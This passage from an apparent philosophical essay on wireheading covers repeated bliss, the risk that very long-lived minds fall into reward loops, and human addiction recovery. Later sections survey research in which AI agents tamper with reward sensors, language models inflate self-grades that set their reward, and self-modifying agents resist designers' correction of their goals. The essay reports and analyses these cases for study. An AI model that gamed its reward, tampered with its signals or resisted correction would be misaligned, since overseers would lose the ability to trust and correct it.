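Bostrom's brains run side by side, but both positions can also be applied to the emulation's afternoons, which come one after another. If Unification holds across time, a million runs of the perfect afternoon are worth exactly as much as one, whereas under Duplication they are worth a million times as much. Duplication is easier to believe when the experience is painful. If the owner of an emulation ran the same hour of agony a million times, it would be a poor defence to say that only the first run did any harm.

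A compromise in which repeated pleasures count for less and less has odd results if repeated pains keep their full weight. Most people wouldn't want to discount pain, because the millionth hour of agony seems as bad as the first. Suppose the pleasure of the perfect afternoon is worth 10 the first time and loses 1 per cent of its value with each repeat. Its total value can't exceed 1,000, however long the loop lasts. Suppose the afternoon also includes a slight headache worth −1 every time. The first afternoon is worth 9 overall. After about 230 afternoons, the pleasure of each new one counts for less than the headache, and by about the thousandth, the headaches have outweighed all the pleasure so far. Yet the emulation would have noticed no change and would have been delighted with every afternoon.

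Objective-list theorists can explain more simply what is wrong with the loop. The pleasure of the millionth afternoon may count in full, but goods such as achievement and friendship don't build up in the same way. Writing the same symphony twice isn't two achievements, and a friendship can't deepen if one friend forgets every meeting. By repeating the afternoon, the emulation loses whatever it could have written or learned afterward.

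### Wanting without enjoyment

Suppose the architect's device is faulty and stimulates wanting without liking. For a million years she wants the next second of current more than anything else, and she always gets it but never enjoys it.

Hedonism no longer supports using the device, because her life contains no pleasure. Her life is therefore worth nothing, or less than nothing if the craving is unpleasant, and almost any ordinary life would have been better for her. An objective-list theorist will agree, since she now lacks even pleasure, which was the only good on the list that she had.

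This assumes that pleasure is a kind of feeling, a view that Crisp (2006) calls internalism and defends in *Hedonism reconsidered*. Externalists hold instead that an experience is enjoyable if the person has the right attitude to it, such as desiring it. If any kind of wanting were enough, the architect would be enjoying herself after all. But externalists can require a specific kind of desire. Nozick, for example, defines a pleasure as a feeling that a person desires at least partly for how it feels. By that definition the architect may still not be enjoying herself, because her craving may not be for a feeling at all, just as Heath's patient kept pressing his button to recover a memory.

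Desire theories are harder to reconcile with the judgment that the loop is bad for the architect, because a simple one implies that her life goes very well. She has an extremely strong desire and satisfies it every second. Parfit attacked this kind of theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the example of a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A person who takes it wakes every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and always has plenty. If a life is better the more satisfied desires it contains, the addiction improves this person's life, but most people would prefer not to have it.

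Parfit's remedy was to count only "global" desires, which are about how one's life as a whole should go. The architect's life would then be a success only if she wanted, on reflection, to spend it craving something she didn't enjoy. Portenoy's patient clearly didn't want that, since she begged people to limit her access to the stimulator.

The three theories therefore disagree sharply about steady bliss but largely agree about empty craving, so a person can have good reason to avoid empty craving without deciding which theory is right. The difference between the two states matters most to a hedonist, who might choose the device for the bliss. If bliss is worth 10 a year, craving is worth nothing and an ordinary life is worth 5, a hedonist should refuse a device that is more likely than not to produce craving. A short trial might not show which state the device produces, because craving would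 also make them want to continue.

### Happier lives without a lever

Some people think humanity should design bliss carefully. The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s for using biotechnology to abolish suffering and raise everyone's hedonic baseline, the level of happiness people tend to return to after good or bad events. In his proposal, people would still feel better at some times than at others, and these differences would continue to guide what they did, but even their worst moments would be pleasant.

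This is much closer to adding 10 to every experience than to setting them all at 100. With a higher baseline, the architect could go on designing concert halls and still be less pleased with the bad ones than the good ones. A hedonist would get most of the happiness they hoped for, and the life would keep everything on an objective-list theorist's list. The idea is not entirely speculative. *Wireheading Done Right* points out that some lucky people are already happy most of the time because of how they were born.

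The main objection is that feelings should fit what happens. Nozick thought we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". Under Pearce's scheme, the architect would feel worse than usual if her sister died, but she would still feel good, and many people would think she had lost something by being unable to grieve. A defender can reply that grief is terrible to go through and that the architect could still honour her sister. People split almost evenly over Hindriks and Douven's pill, which suggests that they are divided about this.

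Andrés Gómez Emilsson's *Wireheading Done Right* is more sympathetic to wireheading itself. It distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the excitement of stimulants, exercise or looking forward to something. Slow euphoria is the contentment of opioids or a hug. Spiritual euphoria comes from a sense of the big picture, and people may seek it through prayer, philosophy or psychedelic drugs. Drugs that produce the first two kinds lead to tolerance and leave the user feeling the opposite afterwards, so taking more of them is a poor way to stay happy.

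Removing these after-effects wouldn't be enough, in his view, because a person might then get stuck in one kind of bliss. Fast euphoria is especially risky because it reinforces whatever the person is doing. People on methamphetamine often spend tens of hours on a single repetitive task. He wants wireheads to avoid relying on one kind of euphoria and to combine their happiness with systematic exploration of possible states of consciousness.

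Gómez Emilsson also has some evidence about which good moods last. He studied how hundreds of thousands of users of a social network moved between moods, which they chose from a list of 176. People who called themselves "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in good moods unusually long, and so did those who gave religious or spiritual reasons for how they felt. He doubts that spirituality would work for everyone. People who are already content may also be more likely to call themselves blessed.

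Varied bliss has an advantage over the architect's device, because a mind that moves between different states has more chances to notice that something is wrong. But variety of feeling won't satisfy someone who cares about friendship or achievement, since a mind could rotate through three euphorias for a million years without meeting anyone. The exploration is more promising, because a mind that learned how its own feelings worked would at least be discovering something true.

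Both proposals share a difficulty. *Wireheading Done Right* observes that a mind that can change how good things feel can make itself believe it lives in the best possible world. It could believe this as easily with a warehouse of table legs as with a rich and varied life.

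## Whether the danger grows with the length of a life

Even a mind with a tiny chance each year of falling into a reward loop might be almost certain to end up in one if it lived long enough. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Some reward loops are trapping states, so a mind that enters one never leaves.
2. In every year that a mind is free, it has some chance of entering such a loop.
3. That chance doesn't fall fast enough as the mind gets older.

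If all three are true, the probability that the mind is still free of a loop falls towards zero as the years go by.

No single author seems to have stated the argument in this form. The nearest published version, in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), is about societies: if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, we should expect it to end up in one eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) work out similar mathematics for death in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*. The argument about minds doesn't require a mind to run out of states first, unlike the claim that a finite, closed system must eventually repeat itself.

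### How the risk adds up

Suppose a free mind's chance of entering a trapping loop is *h*<sub>1</sub> in its first year, *h*<sub>2</sub> in its second, and so on. The probability that it is still free after *n* years is

(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *h*<sub>*n*</sub>)

If the entry rate is always one in a million per year, the chance of staying out of a loop for *n* years is 0.999999<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to a half after about 693,000 years. Only 1 per cent of minds would be in a loop after 10,000 years, so a life of a few thousand years is fairly safe at this rate. At one in a thousand, half of all minds would be in a loop after 693 years. Nobody knows the true rate, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either figure.

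If the risk falls quickly enough, however, some minds are never trapped, no matter how long they live. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and halves in each century after that. The risks add up to no more than 2 per cent (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so about 98 per cent of minds are never trapped. But if the risk stopped falling at some level above zero, however small, every mind would eventually be trapped.

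A risk can also keep falling for ever, but too slowly to leave any chance of escaping it for ever. Suppose it is 1 per cent in the first century, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so the chance of staying free for ever is zero. But the sum grows so slowly that half of all minds would still be free after nearly 10<sup>30</sup> centuries. "Almost surely in the end" can therefore be true and have no practical importance.

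The chance of leaving a loop makes a bigger difference. Suppose that each year a free mind has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a loop, and a mind in a loop has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting out. Entries and exits soon balance, and the share of minds in a loop settles at the entry rate divided by the sum of the two rates, or about 0.1 per cent.

| Assumption | In a loop after 10,000 years | After a million years | In the long run |
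|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million each year, no exit | 1% | 63% | All |
| 1% in the first century, then halving | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% in the first century, then ½%, ⅓%, ¼% … | 5% | 9% | All |
| One in a million each year, with a one-in-a-thousand exit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even in the last row, nearly every mind enters a loop sooner or later and stays for a thousand years on average. The calculation also assumes that every loop has an exit, and that a mind is as likely to leave in its nine-hundredth year there as in its first.

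### How people get out of addictions

Addiction is the closest human equivalent to wireheading, and researchers have measured how often people recover from it. The best figures come from an American survey of more than 42,000 adults. Lopez-Quintero, Hasin and colleagues (2010) used it in *Probability and predictors of remission from lifetime nicotine, alcohol, cannabis, or cocaine* to estimate how many people who had ever been dependent on a drug later recovered. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, fitted curves to their results and found that roughly the same proportion of the remaining addicts recovered each year, however long they had been addicted.

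The table lists those results alongside the share of users who ever become dependent, which comes from the same survey, as reported on Drug Policy Facts. The yearly chance of recovery is calculated from the time it took half of the dependent people to recover.

| Drug | Users who ever become dependent | Half have recovered after | Yearly chance of recovery | Still dependent much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
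| Cocaine | 21% | 4 years | 16% | About 5%, well into their 40s |
| Cannabis | 9% | 6 years | 11% | About 8%, well into their 50s |
| Alcohol | 23% | 16 years | 4% | More than 15%, well into their 60s |

Other estimates of recovery are similar or more hopeful. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible* cites a review in which about one in six people dependent on cannabis recovered each year. According to *Long-term courses of alcohol dependence*, 66 to 78 per cent of alcohol-dependent people who get no treatment or self-help recover.

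With exit rates like these, a loop lasting a thousand years would be practically impossible. Even at alcohol's rate of 4 per cent a year, only about two drinkers in a billion billion would still be dependent after that long. Anyone who thinks reward loops are likely to be permanent has to explain why they would be so much harder to leave than the worst habits people have now.

One possible explanation is in the last column of the table. If everyone recovered at the same constant rate, only about 1 per cent of people who became dependent on cocaine at 20 would still be dependent at 45. For cannabis, about 2 per cent would still be dependent at 55. The survey found several times as many. Some people evidently recover much more slowly than others, and human lives are too short to show whether they would ever recover. Over 25 years, a group that recovers at 1 per cent a year looks much like a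 group that never recovers, but over a thousand years almost everyone in the first group would recover.

For a very long life, the average exit rate matters less than the share of loops that have no exit. Suppose 5 per cent of loops were permanent, and each free mind had a one-in-a-million chance per year of entering a loop of any kind. Half of all minds would be permanently trapped after about 14 million years. Exits from the other 95 per cent of loops would make this take twenty times longer than if every loop were permanent, but would not prevent it.

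The findings for heroin are less encouraging. Marel, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, followed 615 Australians, most of whom were starting treatment. Nearly all were dependent at the start. Of the 401 interviewed 18 to 20 years later, 14.5 per cent were dependent and 24.4 per cent had used heroin in the past month. All the improvement had happened by the eleventh year. It might have stopped because everyone who could recover had done so, or because relapses had come to balance recoveries. In the second case, someone who lived for thousands of years under the same conditions would spend about a seventh of that time dependent on heroin, in many separate spells.

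By then the group's average age was in the forties, and 109 of the original 615 had died. Deaths reduce the number of addicts without anyone recovering. *Buprenorphine maintenance program with contracted work/education* cites three studies that followed heroin users for 20 to 33 years. In one of them 41 per cent were drug-free and 18 per cent were dead, but in another only 5 per cent were drug-free and 40 per cent were dead. *Five-year mortality after acute poisoning* cites a study of treated patients in which death did more than abstinence to reduce the number of drug users as they aged. A mind that can't die could stop being addicted only by recovering, so for our purposes only the recoveries should count.

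### Would a digital mind keep these exits?

Whether the figures for people apply to an emulation depends on why people recover. Heyman links quitting to marriage, more schooling, a higher income, money worries, fear of the courts, and concern about what children and parents think. Addicts often say they stopped because they wanted to be better parents or to stop embarrassing their families. In the American survey, only 16 per cent of currently dependent people were getting any treatment. Heyman concludes that addicts keep the ability to choose, and that they quit when their options change or when they start to weigh the future and other people's needs.

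These are correlations, and people with stable marriages and good jobs may differ in other ways that make quitting easier. *Assisted resolution and self-change* reports that people who recover alone have fewer and less complex problems than those who seek help. But if Heyman is even partly right, most of the pressure to quit comes from outside the addiction, and an emulation in a reward loop might feel little of it. It needs no wages, so the loop can't ruin it financially, and it has no liver to damage. Its children may have grown up four hundred years ago. If it runs a thousand times faster than its friends, their monthly calls will seem to come about 83 years apart.

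The emulation could also delete any shame or worry that might have made it stop, but its friends could restore it from a saved copy. Its exit rate might therefore be much higher than a person's or practically zero, depending on who else is around and what they can do.

Human recovery also depends on institutions. Nearly half of the Australians Marel and colleagues traced were still in treatment after 18 to 20 years, and all of them had received some treatment during the study. A reward loop that lasts ten thousand years could easily continue after every clinic that might have ended it has closed.

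### New temptations and faster clocks

The most dangerous period often comes early. According to figures from Drug Policy Facts, about 70 per cent of the cocaine users who ever become dependent do so within ten years of first trying it. For alcohol the share is about half. Nicotine is different, because 67.5 per cent of users eventually become dependent but only 15.6 per cent do so in the first decade. For some drugs at least, the risk from a particular temptation falls with time, either because the vulnerable users are already dependent or because many of the others stop using the drug.

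But a mind that lives for thousands of years would keep encountering new kinds of stimulation. Suppose one appears every century and has a 1 per cent chance in total of trapping the mind. After a hundred of them, the mind would have a 63 per cent chance of having been trapped at least once, even if nearly all the risk from each came in its first few decades.

Later temptations may also be stronger. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger expect ways of stimulating the reward system to multiply and become cheaper. The system is now well protected because it lies deep in the brain and few healthy people would have surgery to reach it. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine implants made of tiny particles that their owner can steer. Someone who got them for another purpose might keep moving them a little closer to the reward circuits,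 much as people increase the dose of a painkiller.

Turchin and Denkenberger also think emulations are likely to slip into wireheading because they would have more direct access to their own reward systems. Such access makes wireheading easier, but an emulation wouldn't necessarily use it, and Turchin and Denkenberger don't estimate how often that would happen. An emulation could also lock its reward settings or leave the controls with someone else.

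The danger also depends on how fast a mind runs. Finnveden and colleagues quote the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks a typical emulation might live through a thousand years while an ordinary human lives through one. If the risk comes from the emulation's own moods and decisions, it probably builds up in the emulation's time. At a risk of one in a million per subjective year, half of these minds would be in loops after 693 calendar years. If the risk comes mainly from new inventions made by slower people, it builds up in calendar time, and a fast mind would experience long intervals between them. The worst case combines temptations from within with rescuers who live a thousand times more slowly.

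### Can a mind keep its values from drifting?

A person might resist using a pleasure electrode for three hundred years and then gradually become someone who doesn't see the harm in it. If minds could prevent this gradual change, the risk might fall quickly enough to defeat the argument that the danger grows with the length of a life.

Finnveden and colleagues explain why software could preserve values much better than brains do. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each piece of data and go by the majority. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at the next check, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a trillion, and the majority of five about once in 10<sup>17</sup>. Calculations can be protected the same way, by having several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. This takes little extra hardware,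 because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Storing the copies in different places protects against fires and earthquakes.

This deals with damage to the data but, as Finnveden and colleagues say, not with changes that come from the program working properly. If an emulation tries a device, loves it and comes to care about nothing else, no data has been damaged, and error correction will preserve the new values as reliably as it would have preserved the old ones. It could even make matters worse, because the slow drift it prevents might lead some minds into a loop but others out of one after a few centuries.

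Finnveden and colleagues suggest other precautions for an institution run by artificial minds. For each important decision, it could restart an early version of a mind and explain the situation from scratch. It could start many copies, give them the arguments in different orders, and see whether they agreed. An early version could also hear an honest summary of what a later version wanted, and raise the alarm if it was confident that the later version had broken a rule the early one never wanted broken. A summary can make a good decision sound terrible, so the early version would need to be very sure before objecting. It could easily be that sure if the later version had spent three hundred years pressing a reward button.

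Finnveden and colleagues warn that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and a person who went back to an earlier state every century would hardly be living a long life. An institution very afraid of drift might also shut out unfamiliar arguments and even halt technological progress. A mind that protected itself this way would avoid most loops, but only by refusing most of the experiences that make a long life worth having.

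They also point out that if dangerous stable states ever become permanently very unlikely, something must already have stabilised. A mind whose risk had fallen for good would have reached a kind of safe permanent state. A mind may therefore become immune before it becomes trapped. If a free mind has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming trapped each year and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of becoming immune, about 1 per cent of minds end up trapped and 99 per cent end up safe. Whether a long life is dangerous then depends on how these two chances compare rather than on how long the life is.

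Sandberg and Armstrong also suggest keeping several copies that face independent risks, with survivors quickly replacing any that are lost. If each copy has a chance *μ* of being lost in a given period, the chance of losing all *N* at once is *μ*<sup>*N*</sup>, and they prove that the number of copies needs to grow only logarithmically with time to leave some chance of surviving for ever. The same method works for loops. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being trapped per century, and a mind keeps as many copies as there are digits in the number of the current century, so that it has one copy through the ninth century and two through the ninety-ninth. The chance that there is always at least one free copy is then about 90 per cent.

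The weakness is the assumption that the risks to each copy are independent. Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that affect all the copies identically to dominate in practice. Copies of one mind have the same tastes and will probably hear about the same new device, so better protection against separate accidents won't help if every copy finds that device irresistible. The other copies also don't help one that is caught, which will keep pressing its button unless someone restores it.

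### Societies of wireheads

A long-lived mind's chance of rescue depends partly on whether the people around it are free of wireheading themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger are mainly concerned that wireheading could spread through society. They argue that new methods of stimulation could spread as knowledge, such as instructions for adjusting a common implant, so the police would have no supply to cut off. People without jobs, living on a basic income, would have more time for these methods. If enough people stopped working, having children and looking after themselves, the population could shrink and the civilisation could decline or even collapse.

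They set demanding conditions for this. The method would have to be easy to use, encourage its users to share it, and appear harmless until it was already widespread. A method that killed people quickly would frighten others off, and one that harmed them very slowly would give society time to adapt. One of their more outlandish scenarios is a "happiness pandemic", in which gut bacteria are engineered to produce a euphoric drug, the bacteria escape, and carriers gladly pass them on.

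These fears have only modest historical support. Turchin and Denkenberger admit that addictions have caused lasting social problems but never a global catastrophe, and that most people don't try hard drugs even though they know about them and could get them. They think wireheading is very unlikely to cause human extinction by itself, because it is hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at once. The variety of available pleasures also protects people, since someone who moves between many of them is living something like an ordinary life.

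But these reassurances concern a few generations, and a society of very long-lived minds could deteriorate more gradually. Suppose one in a thousand free minds enters a loop each year, and trapped minds leave at the same rate. If they leave on their own, half the population is free in the long run. But if they can leave only when a free mind rescues them, their exit rate is multiplied by the share of minds still free. Rescuers become scarcer as more are caught, and after 100,000 years only about 1 per cent of minds are free. This model is very simple, but it shows why a mind's exit rate can't be treated as a fixed property of that mind.

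### Would selection favour minds that resist?

A common reply is that wireheads lose out to everyone else. Tomasik (2014) asked the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber whether artificial minds were likely to wirehead, and Schmidhuber answered that the survivors would be the ones that didn't. Tomasik argues that evolution works the same way in animals, since if a drug is common in a species' surroundings, natural selection will eventually favour individuals that don't find it very rewarding.

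Tomasik also suspects wireheading may be rare even without selection. Simple agents don't know how to do it, and sophisticated ones can see that it would damage their current goals. Artificial minds might guard those goals more carefully than people do, and store them with error correction. Tomasik calls this speculative and allows that a mind could still wirehead by accident, for example by changing itself without realising that the change would corrupt its goals. Over a very long life, such accidents may be the main danger to a mind that would never wirehead on purpose.

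Turchin and Denkenberger agree that selection would probably prevent a whole civilisation from getting stuck in wireheading, and they expect it to favour minds that follow rules about what they ought to do over minds that follow reward. They are unsure whether there would be time to adapt. Selection needs many generations or many copies, so it would be very weak in a society of immortals who seldom reproduce. It would also favour whatever spreads, which may not be what the survivors value. Tomasik points out that films, video games and sex with birth control satisfy human desires without improving our survival or power, so competitors who cared for none of them could have an advantage over us. Selection strong enough to eliminate wireheads might also eliminate music. It might even favour some loops, if workers who were reset every morning were more profitable to their owners than workers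 who remembered the day before.

Even if selection works as its defenders hope, it changes the makeup of a population without freeing the individuals who are trapped. Imagine a thousand minds, of which 500 fall into permanent loops and the other 500 resist and double in number every century. After a thousand years there are 512,000 free minds, and the trapped share has dropped from half to about 0.1 per cent. All 500 original wireheads are still in their loops, even though their small share makes wireheading look like a minor problem. In the wild they would have starved, but a society rich enough to support half a million minds could easily keep them alive and stimulated.

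## When foresight is enough: the theory and experiments on artificial agents

Selection does not help minds that are already trapped, so a long-lived mind would do much better never to enter a loop. It is hard to settle whether people could avoid one just by understanding the trap beforehand. The question is easier for idealised artificial agents, because a theorist can specify exactly what an agent knows and how it ranks its options. Some of these agents wirehead even though they foresee everything that will happen, while others need only foresight to avoid it.

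### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to change anything the agent observes. The agent has unlimited computing power and always does whatever it expects to bring the most utility, a number for how well things are going by its own standard. Ring and Orseau compare four such agents that get utility from different things.

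A reinforcement-learning agent gets utility from the reward it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be sure that the box works. Suppose the agent believes the box is real with probability *p*, and that if so it would average *r* per step without using it. Using the box has an expected reward of at least *p* per step, since it gives a reward of 1 if it is real. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), since the agent would average *r* if the box is real and at most 1 if it isn't. The agent will therefore use the box if *p* is above 1/(2 − *r*), and may use it at lower probabilities. This threshold is 67 per cent for an agent that averages 0.5 without the box and 91 per cent for one that averages 0.9.

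A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when it observes that it has reached its goal, and each step it takes to get there halves the amount. So it programs the box to show it the signs of success. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent will use the box even if it assigns only a 1 in 100 chance to the box being real. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility from guessing its next observation correctly, so it makes the box show something perfectly predictable.

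Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It gets utility from observations that teach it about the world, and the box can show it only what it has put there itself. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments rather than complete proofs.

Ring and Orseau also compare the agents with drug users. The reinforcement-learning agent changes only the reward it sees, so unlike a person on drugs, it can still think clearly and follow events. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see of the world, which Ring and Orseau think is closer to the human case.

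The clear-headed agent may be the more worrying one. Ring and Orseau also let the world alter the agents' programs, and found that under some conditions a reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy was the same as that of an agent whose only aim was to survive unaltered. This fits Bostrom's conjecture that an agent in control of its own reward would defend it. A survival agent can also get stuck, because it may never repeat an action that once led to its program being briefly deleted, even if the danger has long gone.

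A warning would not help the reinforcement-learning agent, because it already knows what the box does and uses it for that reason.

### Judging by the world instead of the signal

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a different kind of agent, which uses its observations to build a model of the world and then judges how well things are going in that model. Hibbard gives his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness and judges it by what he believes about them, not by what he can see at the moment. A fake picture of happy dogs wouldn't help them and would make it harder for him to look after them. He still watches films, but he knows they are make-believe and doesn't use them to update his beliefs about the real world.

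In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) applies this to drugs. He thinks he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

Hibbard supports the proposal with examples rather than a general proof. A practical difficulty is that the designer has to describe what the agent should care about before the agent has learned its model of the world. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent has nothing to aim at.

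Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, found a deeper problem. An agent's sensors are part of the world, so an agent can value a state of the world in which its sensor shows the maximum reward. Such an agent will tamper with its sensor, however good its model is. Hibbard's agent is safe only if what it values doesn't depend on the state of its own reward channel. A person who thinks that only pleasure matters doesn't meet this condition, and could understand a pleasure electrode perfectly and still want one.

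Everitt and Hutter also consider agents that are unsure what is valuable and learn it from rewards. Suppose an agent playing chess thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. Losing is worth −⅓ on average, so the agent should instead steer for a neutral position, which is worth 0. But it could lose deliberately and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. Because that reading fits only the theory that losing is good, the agent can foresee becoming certain that it did the right thing, and it values the plan at 1.

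Similarly, a long-lived person who wasn't sure whether bliss was all that mattered might take a drug that made them certain it was, and afterwards feel that the question was settled.

Everitt and Hutter propose allowing the agent to take only actions that, on average, leave its beliefs about what is valuable unchanged. The agent can still learn from rewards, but it can't gain by controlling what it learns from them. They prove that this removes the incentive to wirehead. However, the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and a life of a thousand years contains many of both. They also point out that an agent with no incentive to wirehead could still do it by accident, or someone else could do it to the agent.

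### Three agents and one device

Instead of tampering with a sensor, which leaves its goals as they were, a mind that can modify itself might change the goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what each change would do and judges the results by its current goals. "Harmless" here means that the agent does as well by its original goals as it would without the ability.

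They compare three agents. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have then. The name is slightly misleading, since this agent needn't care about pleasure. An ignorant agent judges by its current goals but doesn't foresee that changing them would affect what it does later. A realistic agent also judges by its current goals but foresees this effect.

Suppose each of them is an architect with a thousand years to live, and each year of designing buildings is worth 6 by her current goals. Someone offers her a device. Her first year on it would be a pleasant rest, worth 8 by her current goals, but it would also make her want only to stay on the device. Each year after the first would be worth only 1 by her current goals, though every year on the device would be worth 10 by her new ones.

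| Agent | Expected value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 6,000 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 8 + 6 × 999 = 6,002 | 6,000 | Accepts |
| Realistic | 8 + 1 × 999 = 1,007 | 6,000 | Refuses |

Only the ignorant architect benefits from a warning. She expects to go back to her buildings after a year, and if someone tells her she won't, her estimate drops from 6,002 to 1,007 and she refuses. The hedonistic architect has already taken the change into account and likes the device because of it. The realistic architect would refuse even without a warning.

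The ignorant architect shouldn't need to find the warning very convincing, provided that she gives distant years their full weight. If she gives it a probability *p* of being true, accepting is worth 6,002 − 4,995*p*, which is less than 6,000 once *p* is above about 1 in 2,500. The threshold is this low because so many years are at stake.

A longer life also affects the three architects differently. The ignorant architect gains 2 units by her own reckoning, however long she expects to live. Each extra year adds 4 units to the hedonistic architect's case for accepting the device and 5 units to the realistic architect's case for refusing it. If the realistic architect had only one year left, she should accept, because 8 is more than 6.

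Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent following any optimal strategy makes only harmless changes to itself. But they assume the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and how. That assumption fails for a mind that slides into a loop through many small changes, or one that doesn't realise a painkiller implant will also affect its desires.

The theorem also doesn't cover the delusion box. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a chess-playing program finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal so that every position counts as perfect. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because it would then play worse chess. But if its goal were to receive the reward for winning, it might still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. Complete protection therefore requires a mind to judge changes to itself by its current goals, and to have goals about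 the world rather than its own reward signal.

This protection has a drawback, because a realistic agent defends bad goals as firmly as good ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that it will resist its designers' attempts to correct its goals, and that if its goals are supposed to develop as it learns, it may switch off its own learning. A person who protected their values this strictly at twenty would be safe from the device, but would still have the same values at nine hundred.

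### Why an untried drug pulls weakly

The idealised agents calculate what to do from their goals. Animals, people and most current AI systems learned much of their behaviour from past rewards, and it isn't obvious that they aim at reward. A writer using the name TurnTrout argued in 2022 that they generally don't. The online question *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes the dispute that followed.

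The argument depends on what reward does during learning. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot waters a plant. Each press strengthens whatever was happening in the robot just before, probably something like noticing dry soil and reaching for the can. The robot may never have represented the button, so the training gives it no particular reason to care about the button. If it later learns what the button does, it may foresee that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to do so again and leave the plants to die. A robot that had come to care about plants would then refuse, as the realistic architect does.

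This would explain why most people who hear that a drug is extremely rewarding don't seek it out. They have learned to care about their children, their friends and their work, and can see that the drug would threaten these things.

The writer Gwern replied that a broad range of learning algorithms do aim at reward. The disagreement is partly about which systems are meant. A program that predicts how much reward each plan will bring and chooses the highest total clearly aims at reward, but one that has only had certain responses strengthened may not. A language model is a harder case because it has usually been trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement training begins. Thoughts about getting reward could therefore already be present, and reinforcement training could strengthen them.

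In people, whether foresight prevents wireheading may depend on whether they have already tried it. A participant in *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of the research company Numenta, suggests a possible mechanism. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, don't understand the world and only store which patterns of activity in the cortex have led to reward. In someone who has never wireheaded, the thought "I am going to wirehead now" has never led to reward, so it produces no drive. The more general thought "I am going to feel really good" has led to reward, but the drive it produces is weaker, and concern for one's family can outweigh it. After a single try, the specific thought has led to an enormous reward, and the brain starts to promote it constantly.

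The learning rule described earlier for the rat's lever can illustrate this with rough numbers. Suppose the general hope of feeling good pulls a person towards the electrode with a strength of 2, and concern for their family pulls them away with a strength of 5. The specific thought of using the electrode starts at 0, so the person refuses. If they try it once, get a reward of 100, and the brain corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error, the specific thought rises to 10 and the total pull towards the electrode becomes 12, against 5. The person knows everything they knew before and cares about their family just as much, but they now feel driven to use the electrode.

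This account is informal and simplified, and it probably exaggerates the effect of a single try. Most people who use cocaine never become dependent, and many of Harada and colleagues' mice largely gave up the laser once it brought shocks. Still, the account may explain why Portenoy's patient could know exactly what her stimulator was doing to her and demand it back. It also suggests that foresight is most useful before the first try, when the pull is still weak.

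The order of events could matter even more for an artificial mind. The same writer expects that a "baby" artificial mind with easy access to its own reward would try it at once and then do nothing else. An adult mind that already cared about other things might decline, though the writer has no idea how likely that is. An emulation that had tried the reward could recover in an unusual way, by being restored from a copy made before its first try. The restored copy wouldn't remember what happened, so someone would have to tell it why it shouldn't try again.

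### Experiments with artificial agents

As with the circling boat, nothing in these experiments suggests that the agents feel anything, so the results can't show how strongly a conscious mind would be tempted.

In an early example from 2018, Behzadan and colleagues studied simple learning agents playing the video game Snake. Metoyer (2026) recounts in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that they worked out the conditions under which the agents developed "addictive" behaviour towards a drug-like reward. When Burda and colleagues gave curiosity-rewarded agents a television and a way to change its channel, the agents' learning slowed drastically. So a real program built to seek surprises can waste a lot of time on something that teaches it nothing useful, even though Ring and Orseau's idealised knowledge-seeker avoids the delusion box.

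Africa and Ting found that language models overrated their own work more when their grades set their reward. When the models graded their own news summaries under this arrangement, the average grade was about 0.92 above their actual accuracy. When the grades had no effect on the reward, they were still about 0.55 too high. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control of the reward seems to account for the remaining 0.37. On arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where right answers are clear, the models overrated themselves only when the grades set their reward.

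These models didn't need to plan to cheat, because training rewarded high grades and so reinforced them. The models never weighed up the alternatives, so they could not have used a warning.

Metoyer's own experiment, from November 2026, is more surprising because the loop wasn't even the most rewarding option. The agents had to find a key in a small grid world, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. They also had three artificial needs: to explore, pick things up and open doors. These needs grew over time, and the agents got a reward for relieving them. Some agents also had an action that only reset all three needs to zero.

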